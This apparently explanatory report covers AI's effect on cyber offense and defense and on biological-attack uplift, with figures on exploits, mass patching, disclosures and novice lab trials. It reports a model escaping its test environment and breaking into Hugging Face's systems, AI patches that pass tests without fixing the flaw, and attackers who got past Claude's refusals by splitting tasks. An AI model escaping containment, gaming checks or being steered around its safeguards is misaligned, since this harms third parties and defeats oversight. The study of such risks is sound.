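AI has quickly reduced the skill needed to exploit known software flaws. In one experiment, Anthropic asked its models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Researchers have found similar abilities with Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. LinuxSecurity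 describes K-Repro, a project that gave AI agents the public patches for 100 real Linux flaws. In reproducing the flaws, the agents could do some work that had previously required experienced researchers, though people still had to check the results.

Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues at Epoch AI then tested whether an attacker could do this with a model that anyone can download. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, they gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public at the time of release and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six. The attack would have copied a file from the computer of a person who visited the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies supplying the model, including Z.ai, stopped the work, but Ament and colleagues had described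 it as a security exercise.

The computing for each attack cost about $1,000, but the Firefox work as a whole cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of six releases. Much of the total went to building a realistic test environment and running early trials. An attacker who continued for a year of weekly releases would bring the average down to roughly $3,000 per release, which a criminal group could afford but a casual amateur could not.

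The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. The same attacks should now be harder, at least until someone finds a replacement for it.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though the researchers spent about another $100,000 trying. The same model got very different results against two browsers on similar budgets, which suggests that a program's defenses still matter a good deal. Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

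Their main advice is to release fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes into the next weekly release, which every user installs immediately. An attacker who needs 48 hours to turn the fix into a working exploit will finish before the release 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours will finish before it 93% of the time. With daily releases, the slower attacker would never finish in time, and the faster one would do so half the time. In practice, users stay exposed for longer, because fixes may spend time in a trial version first and many people put off installing updates.

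Defenders could also keep their fixes private until release, which would close the gap before release but not the one between release and installation. Keeping a program's code secret doesn't help much either. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has shown Mythos working out flaws from Windows updates, for which Microsoft doesn't publish the code. They haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this too.

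### Finding and repairing flaws in bulk

Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. It asked teams to build systems that would find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, and the teams' systems found 77% of them and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

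A year later, OpenAI ran a much larger test on real flaws, setting a group of AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in a single run, which cost $1.2 million, the agents confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. An attacker without an account would first need another way onto the machine.

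Some of the agents looked for the parts of the code most likely to contain flaws, and others examined those parts. The system then tried to exploit each suspected flaw on an isolated machine to rule out false alarms, and finally wrote the patches. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report on a Russian site about open-source software, the agents found 1,724 flaws. For 948 of them, the agents built an exploit that gave them full control. Another 291 let them read information they shouldn't have seen.

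Amprazis (2026) reports in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* that the run took 30 hours. The average cost was about $1,280 per flaw. OpenNET compares this with hacking contests, which pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI used an unreleased model. In this case, defenders therefore benefited from a new ability before attackers could pay to use it.

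But their head start was smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, where attackers could read about them. TechSpot (2026) credits GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including Linux.

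It is also hard to say how much safer Linux has become, because nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains. DARPA, by contrast, could calculate what share of its planted flaws the teams had missed. OpenAI's agents closely examined only about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code, and OpenAI found that stronger models discover more flaws. Linux is probably still some way from saturation, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model uses the term, so attackers with good tools can expect to find flaws that OpenAI missed.

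OpenNET also reports a more encouraging result from kernelCTF, a contest environment in which Google has hardened Linux and removed many of the parts an attacker could target. Only 21 of OpenAI's 948 exploits for taking control, about 2%, worked there. A system administrator can therefore block most such attacks by turning off unneeded features, without knowing about the individual flaws. The protection is far from complete, since OpenAI's agents nearly matched in one run the 26 such exploits that human contestants had managed there in all of 2026.

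A patch protects users only after the maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, have checked and accepted it. OpenAI says the Linux maintainers are moving quickly, but they were already under strain before its announcement. A chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, shows that each new version of the kernel used to fix about 500 security flaws. TechSpot reports that the number has risen to nearly 2,000. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers calling themselves "completely overwhelmed". OpenAI's 948 flaws alone are nearly twice as many as a version used to fix.

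However, Kroah-Hartman's chart counts flaws that maintainers have fixed, so the maintainers who complain of being overwhelmed have also roughly quadrupled their output, probably with some help from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, attributed most of the improvement in the latest version to AI-written fixes. In one part of the kernel, AI had produced more fixes than bug reports. This matters because a good fix saves maintainers some of the work that bug reports create.

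*Patch the Planet* describes OpenAI's programme for repairing open-source software, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits examine every finding before sending it to a maintainer. They reproduce the flaw, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and help write the patch. OpenAI says this is necessary because even the best models produce many false alarms. The $1.2 million bought the computing for the Linux run, but someone else still has to supply the skilled labour that turns its output into safer software.

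### Patches that don't fix the flaw

A patch can stop one known attack without fixing the underlying flaw. Researchers at Northwestern University tested for this using 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they ran AI-written patches against the tests that the project's maintainers wrote for the real fix. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of the patches that seemed to work were therefore wrong or incomplete.

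*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two patches for the same flaw in the programming language PHP. One corrected the faulty logic, as PHP's maintainers had done. The other rejected any unusual input, which prevented the crash but also broke requests that PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests. Many benchmarks check only whether the program still crashes, so they would have counted both as successes. The Northwestern researchers call a patch that hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", since people stop looking for the problem. Such a patch may also help an attacker, because it publicly marks the faulty code and leaves it open to a slightly different attack.

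Benchmarks can also overstate or understate a model's skill for reasons unrelated to its patches. Some agents in the Northwestern study copied the real repair from the web or the project's history. The benchmark also marked one correct patch as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' file. Telling the AI how to build and test a program raised its success rate on bugs in C and C++ by 20 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets and found that all five designed for AI agents had at least one weakness of this kind.

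AI did worse on harder flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study for the password-manager company 1Password, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. The flaws were in widely used software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel, and had been disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers varied how much help the models got, how accurate their instructions were, and whether they had a single attempt or could keep revising a patch until it passed a check.

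A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without breaking anything else. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the test but didn't fix the underlying cause. Sometimes they subtly changed how the program behaved. Before the tests, Mierczuk and colleagues expected AI to fail to fix a flaw, or to add a new one, more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to add or hide problems than to fix them, though AI can still be useful when supervised by engineers who know the code.

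That conclusion probably doesn't hold for ordinary flaws. Mierczuk and colleagues tested only six flaws, and chose ones whose repair involved several parts of a program. AI models also did much of the grading, although people reviewed cases where two models disagreed. In the DARPA contest and the Northwestern study, where the flaws were more varied, AI repaired more than half of them.

Still, the studies are a reason for caution about OpenAI's 948 patches. If those patches failed at the rate the Northwestern researchers found among patches that stopped the crash, about 300 would be inadequate. OpenAI's newer model may well do better than that, and maintainers will catch some of the bad patches. But every patch they have to reject or rewrite takes time they are already short of.

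### Attack time and repair time

Measured in machine time and money, AI attack and AI repair look surprisingly similar:

| Task | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take control of the Zero Energy network (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 15.4 hours (median) | $168 (median) |
| Turn public Firefox fixes into an attack (GLM-5.3) | 12 hours (fastest) | About $1,000 per version, after more than $100,000 of research |
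| Find, confirm and draft patches for 948 Linux flaws (OpenAI's agents) | 30 hours | About $1,280 per flaw |

An attacker is finished once the exploit works, but a defender's draft patch still has to be reviewed, released and installed. Faster models help defenders much less than they help attackers unless these later steps get faster too, which depends largely on staff, testing equipment and automatic updates.

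Defenders have the advantage in scale, because one good patch protects everyone who installs it. The average of $1,280 that OpenAI spent on each Linux flaw could protect millions of machines, while an attacker has to spend something on each new target, even if only $168. A fair cost comparison would therefore include how many machines each side reaches, which none of the experiments measured.

The tests also didn't include an opponent who fought back. Nobody was guarding Zero Energy, and nobody was trying to exploit the Linux flaws while OpenAI's agents repaired them. The repair studies used known attacks and fixed tests, whereas a real attacker would study a new patch and look for a way around it. The results show what AI can do and how much it costs, but we can't conclude from them whether attackers or defenders would win.

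A security team watching Zero Energy could have made a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the team would notice an intruder on average once in every five hours of activity. By the reasoning in Lohn's model, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would then have about a 5% chance of going unnoticed (e^(−15.4/5)). The chance would be 0.02% at GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, but about 35% for its fastest run, which took 5.3 hours. If attacks became three times as fast, the team would still notice most of them, but an attack that now takes 15.4 hours would have about a 36% chance of going unnoticed.

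The real figures could be better or worse. The AI Security Institute noted in July that its simulated networks did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no team to respond to alarms either, so avoiding detection would have helped the Astra models little. A model that had to stay hidden might need much longer.

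## What has happened in real networks

Nobody was guarding the targets in the controlled tests, and no patch had to reach a real user. Evidence from real networks is harder to interpret, because attackers hide and companies choose what to reveal. But in April 2026 Anthropic gave its best hacking model to some companies and kept it from others, so the two groups can be compared.

### Early access for selected companies

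Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The project was meant to use the adaptation buffer, the months before attackers could get a similar model.

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied what happened next. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, at the launch and about 150 more in June.

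Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also barred Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. These rules predate Mythos Preview, so the exclusion was unrelated to flaws in the firms' software. Many of the firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, also make products similar to those of the Glasswing companies, which makes them a reasonable comparison group. However, they did have access to Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's, so the study measures the effect of having Mythos Preview rather than weaker AI, and not the effect of having any AI at all.

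Mosk compared the change in disclosed flaws after April at the Glasswing companies, which had access to the model, with the change at companies without access. A before-and-after count at the Glasswing companies alone would not have isolated the model's effect, because their disclosures might have risen anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosures rose from 100 to 120 at the companies without access and from 100 to 264 at the Glasswing companies. If the Glasswing companies would also have reached 120 without the model, access multiplied their disclosures by 2.2. The method works only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the model.

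### More flaws disclosed, about as many exploited

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026 and found that disclosures at the Glasswing companies rose by a factor of 2.2, or about 36 extra per company per month. A disclosure here is a public record of a flaw, usually published with a fix and a standard identifier called a CVE. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose about two and a half times. The average company's own security team found about four flaws a month before getting access and 32 a month afterward.

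Mosk checked the comparison by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. He also saw no sign that China had changed its disclosure rules around April. A comparison with 26 large companies outside China gave a smaller and less certain increase of roughly 40%. This second comparison had to stop in May, before any of those companies could have received the model, so it covers only two months of access. The effect may have needed longer to build up, but the Chinese comparison may also make Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was.

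Finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody can keep up with the repairs. Mosk checked whether repairs kept up, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers and notes when each fix appears. The Glasswing companies were no slower than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

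These records include only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas the 13 companies' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month. So there may be a large backlog of unrepaired flaws that are not in any public record.

After the launch, attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing companies' newly disclosed flaws. The share exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4%, and it fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the companies' newly disclosed flaws a month, counting the first three months after disclosure. If attackers exploit 6.5 flaws and the number disclosed rises from 340 to 1,000, the share falls from 1.9% to 0.65%, although customers face as many attacks as before.

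Mosk himself explains the fall this way, but calls the explanation "suggestive rather than established". He found no evidence that publishing the extra flaws had helped attackers, though it could have. He also found no fall in the number of zero-days that attackers used, which is the result defenders most want. It may be too early to see one, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before Glasswing began. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling.

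People who publish demonstration exploits kept pace with the extra disclosures. About two thirds more of the Glasswing companies' flaws had public exploit code than before, but attackers didn't exploit more of the flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, their restraint might not last, since cheap AI could give them more capacity. His exploitation figures also cover only flaws published by August, before the events of October.

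The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the companies, all large and American. Public records include only the flaws that companies disclose, so they don't show how many remain. Most importantly for users, Mosk could see when a company released a fix but not whether anyone installed it.

### 37,966 findings and 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, published a much gloomier account of the same project in the same month. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity, takes its main figures from Anthropic's public records, which on 2 November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Garrity also searched other public records for flaws that Anthropic had discovered and found 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of all those published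 in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 suggests that maintainers have fixed fewer than one flaw in 170. But most of the 37,966 are candidates that a model has produced and nobody has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
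|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that reviewers confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Entries marked as disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 |

Among the flaws that maintainers had heard about, the share fixed is 4.3%, and even that is probably too low. Companies and projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so Garrity's own count of 442 suggests that public records omit many fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later Anthropic figure of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws, which is still only about 12%.

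The same article says that the 5,087 flaws were in 680 open-source projects. The ledger has exactly 5,087 entries marked as disclosed, so it seems to cover only open-source software. If so, a flaw that Microsoft finds and repairs in Windows would appear in Mosk's data but not in the ledger.

Both accounts can be true because they mostly cover different groups. Mosk measured some of the world's richest companies repairing their own products. The ledger tracks reports to hundreds of open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic is an extreme example of what money can do, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may be much less serious than the open-source flaws, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but well-funded organisations are clearly the ones that can keep up with repairs.

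Checking reported flaws is a bottleneck, as is repairing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that company staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Maintainers can request a free scan through the new service, but they have to sort through the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed his first 34 reports, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, had confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked. One project isn't enough to show which figure is typical, but maintainers who receive unchecked reports may have to do a lot of work for each real flaw.

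Anthropic is also about to give maintainers less time to fix flaws. Researchers who report a flaw usually wait before publishing the details, often for 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. This is reasonable because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw during the wait. But if a volunteer can't write a fix in 30 days, the details become public while the software is still vulnerable.

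### Black October

The danger of a badly handled disclosure became obvious in October 2026. Security workers call that month "Black October" because several critical flaws became public within days of each other and companies reported a surge in break-ins.

The most important flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports two flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and says that a leak forced PHP's developers to schedule an emergency release. Drew Silcock, a software developer who says he is no security expert, reconstructs the events in his blog post *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026). He writes that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws with the help of closed frontier models. Calif was working for OpenAI's programme to repair open-source software.

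Outside auditors had already noticed one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers had left it alone because they had more urgent problems, couldn't agree on a fix, and knew of no way to exploit it. Leaving such a flaw unfixed is now much riskier, because AI models can sometimes turn a vague description of a weakness into a working attack.

The plan was to keep the flaws secret until the patch came out on 22 October. Then someone mentioned them on a public forum, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official patch appeared. The defenders had found the flaws first, but they lost most of that advantage through poor coordination that no hostile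 developer caused.

The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a later flaw in GitLab, a system that programmers use to store and manage code. It had the highest possible severity rating and affected 12 years of releases. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the volunteers who run Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, updated their GitLab server but were still exposed, because the update alone had not repaired a related flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. They learned this after an attempted attack and had to rebuild the server.

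Some of the harm came from precautions, as when European governments took websites offline on 21 October because of the PHP flaws. Actual break-ins also seem to have increased. BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches in October, many between 30% and 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. The same day, thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

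These figures need careful reading. Some firms compared October with October 2025, but others compared it with the rest of 2026, which could exaggerate the increase because ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's computers and demand payment, normally become busier after the summer. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that some firms saw little change from the year before. Other figures count requests for help, which also rise when people are frightened. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), a security company describes spending days on hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. The firms in the survey also sell protection, so they have some interest in alarming people.

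Still, the surge was probably not only alarm. Sabin reports that at Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now take teams of five to 20 people. Some defenders expect the struggle to last another 12 to 18 months. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, whose early phase favours attackers, though nobody knows how long that phase will last.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

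The events of October made at least one defender of open models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reconsider. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. In his view, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. The prediction of a catastrophe was testable, and it seemed to be failing.

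In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but is "nervous about it". He concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they work with software. But he thinks the harm has so far fallen mainly on people who run large digital products. He sees the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders are responding, and he expects people to muddle through. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a particular web page.

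The events of October don't cleanly test Lambert's view. Defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models, so the worst episode of the month would probably have happened even if nobody had published GLM-5.3's weights. But if Epoch AI is right about how far GLM-5.3 lags, it is less capable than Mythos Preview. In that case, the lack of a disaster in September is weaker evidence than Lambert thought of what an open Mythos would have done in April, when nobody had begun repairing the flaws that Glasswing later found. The evidence counts against the most extreme predictions, but it doesn't show that releasing Mythos's weights would have been harmless.

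### Why small organisations may fall behind

A company like Google can use a frontier model to search its code, pay engineers to check the results, and send the fix to its users automatically. A small hospital or a town council mostly runs software that other people wrote. It depends on someone else to find and repair the flaws, and then it has to install the patches.

More disclosures mean more patches to install. Suppose a supplier publishes 30 serious fixes a month. A customer who installs each one after two days has about two known, unpatched flaws at any moment, while a customer who takes two months has about 60. If AI raises the number of fixes to 66 a month, as in Mosk's estimate, those numbers rise to about four and 132. The extra flaws existed before the supplier found them, but attackers would have had to discover them without a patch to study.

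Attackers haven't yet used many of these extra flaws, at least in the Glasswing companies' products. But automation makes it easier to attack targets that were once too small to be worth the trouble. And security firms tend to turn away new customers when they are fully booked, so an organisation that couldn't afford a standing contract may find no one to help after a break-in.

Small organisations do get some of the benefits. Those that use a large company's online services are protected without installing anything when that company repairs its servers. Mosk also studied outside researchers who earn rewards by reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had specialised in Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. They seem to have moved to software that the model hadn't reached. Part of the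 fall in reports may continue an earlier trend, but if the shift is real, some of the search effort that large companies no longer need is going to other organisations' software.

AI-assisted defense could make the best-protected networks safer while the worst-protected ones become easier to attack. Paying for repairs, automatic updates and shared security staff would probably help the worst-protected networks more than an even better tool for finding flaws would.

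### State, criminal and accidental attacks

The clearest early case of a hostile state using AI for hacking became public in November 2025. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and said the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords that didn't work.

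The attackers got past the model's trained refusals, as people who think safety research is futile would expect. But the model was closed, so Anthropic could see what they were doing, shut down their accounts and warn the victims without the attackers' cooperation.

Another suspected Chinese operation, in October 2026, relied less on any one developer. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports findings by the Israeli security firm Dream. The attacker found about 19,000 exposed firewalls online, devices meant to keep intruders out, and narrowed them to 240 suitable targets. The attacker gained full control of 25, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream observed this on 25 October, four days after the PHP patch came out. The attacker also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

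Dream found Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The style of nearly 40 small programs also suggested that AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that the attacker used AI, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed or which model did what. If one company had closed the attacker's account, the other companies' models would still have been available, and an attacker can run the open-weight ones privately.

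Attribution is often less certain than this. Palo Alto Networks described an intrusion at a European government agency in which the attacker reached stored passwords within two hours, using commands formatted as if for an AI to read. The company first said that the attacker had got in through the PHP flaws, then withdrew that claim. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports the correction, which concerned how the attacker got in, not the signs of AI. The same article describes a suspected North Korean group probing 216 vulnerable systems slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. The security firm CYFIRMA had only moderate confidence in that attribution, and slow probing doesn't require AI.

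The evidence about criminals is weaker still, even though they probably account for far more attacks. The NCSC's warnings describe a trend, not particular crimes. The Binance theft happened during Black October, but that doesn't prove the thieves used AI. As Lambert says, cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before then.

Investigators usually discover an attacker's use of AI through the AI developer's records or through tools the attacker left behind. A careful criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer creates no such records and may leave no tools. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent closed models and careless attackers, and nobody knows what share of attacks now involve AI.

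In July 2026, a model left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. The people running the test didn't intend to attack anyone.

That is hard to reconcile with the common version of the futility argument, in which only malicious people make AI dangerous. We can't infer from one incident how common such accidents will be, and this one was far from a catastrophe. But it is an example of the risk that doesn't come from hostile actors, and developers have good reason to reduce that risk by applying what safety researchers discover. Better containment during tests would help, and so would training that keeps a model within its instructions.

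## Biological attack: trials, screening tests and forecasts

People who doubt that defense can keep pace often point to biology, because protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. A vaccine, the closest equivalent to a patch, takes months to develop, test and manufacture.

A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so an attacker may need only one successful release, while a hacker has to put some effort into each new target. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, defenders eventually win by fixing nearly every flaw. Defenders against biological attacks may never reach that point, because doctors can't vaccinate everyone in advance against every virus that somebody might make. The harm is also harder to undo, since a company can restore its files from a backup but deaths are permanent.

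### What an attacker has to get right

A hacker needs little more than a computer, but someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a workable plan, materials, equipment and the skill to use them. They must also avoid attracting the police or catching the disease too early. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, failed to make an effective biological weapon. A contagious weapon also threatens the attacker's own side, which gives most governments and many terrorist groups a reason to avoid it but would not deter people who want to kill everyone.

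AI helps with some stages of an attack more than others, so how much it raises the risk depends heavily on which stage stops people now. Suppose an attack has four stages (planning, materials, laboratory work and release) and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, which gives the whole attack about a 6% chance of success. If a chatbot raised the chance of a good plan to 90%, the total would rise only to about 11%. But if the novice had started with a 5% chance of a good plan, the same chatbot would raise the total from about 0.6% to 11%, an 18-fold increase.

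Many biologists think laboratory work is the main barrier to a biological attack, because it takes "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this term lumps together very different skills. People can learn to measure tiny volumes or keep their work sterile in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic competence is common. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, say the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Their argument depends heavily on that claim, which is hard to test in public.

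Automation may also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. A novice who relied on such a laboratory would need access to it, which its owner could refuse.

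### Can a chatbot teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Because answering questions is different from doing experiments, the non-profit Active Site tested whether such models help beginners with laboratory work.

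For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught either group the laboratory methods.

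Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. The AI group did better at growing human cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more people in that group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unlike a real attacker, the participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

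A later study of the records complicates the view that the result supports those who stress tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong pieces and four more the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

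If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the weak result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

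AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to only 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

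*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists these trials and several smaller ones (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of help |
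| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Results leaned towards AI, but with too few people to be sure |
| Zhang, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference |

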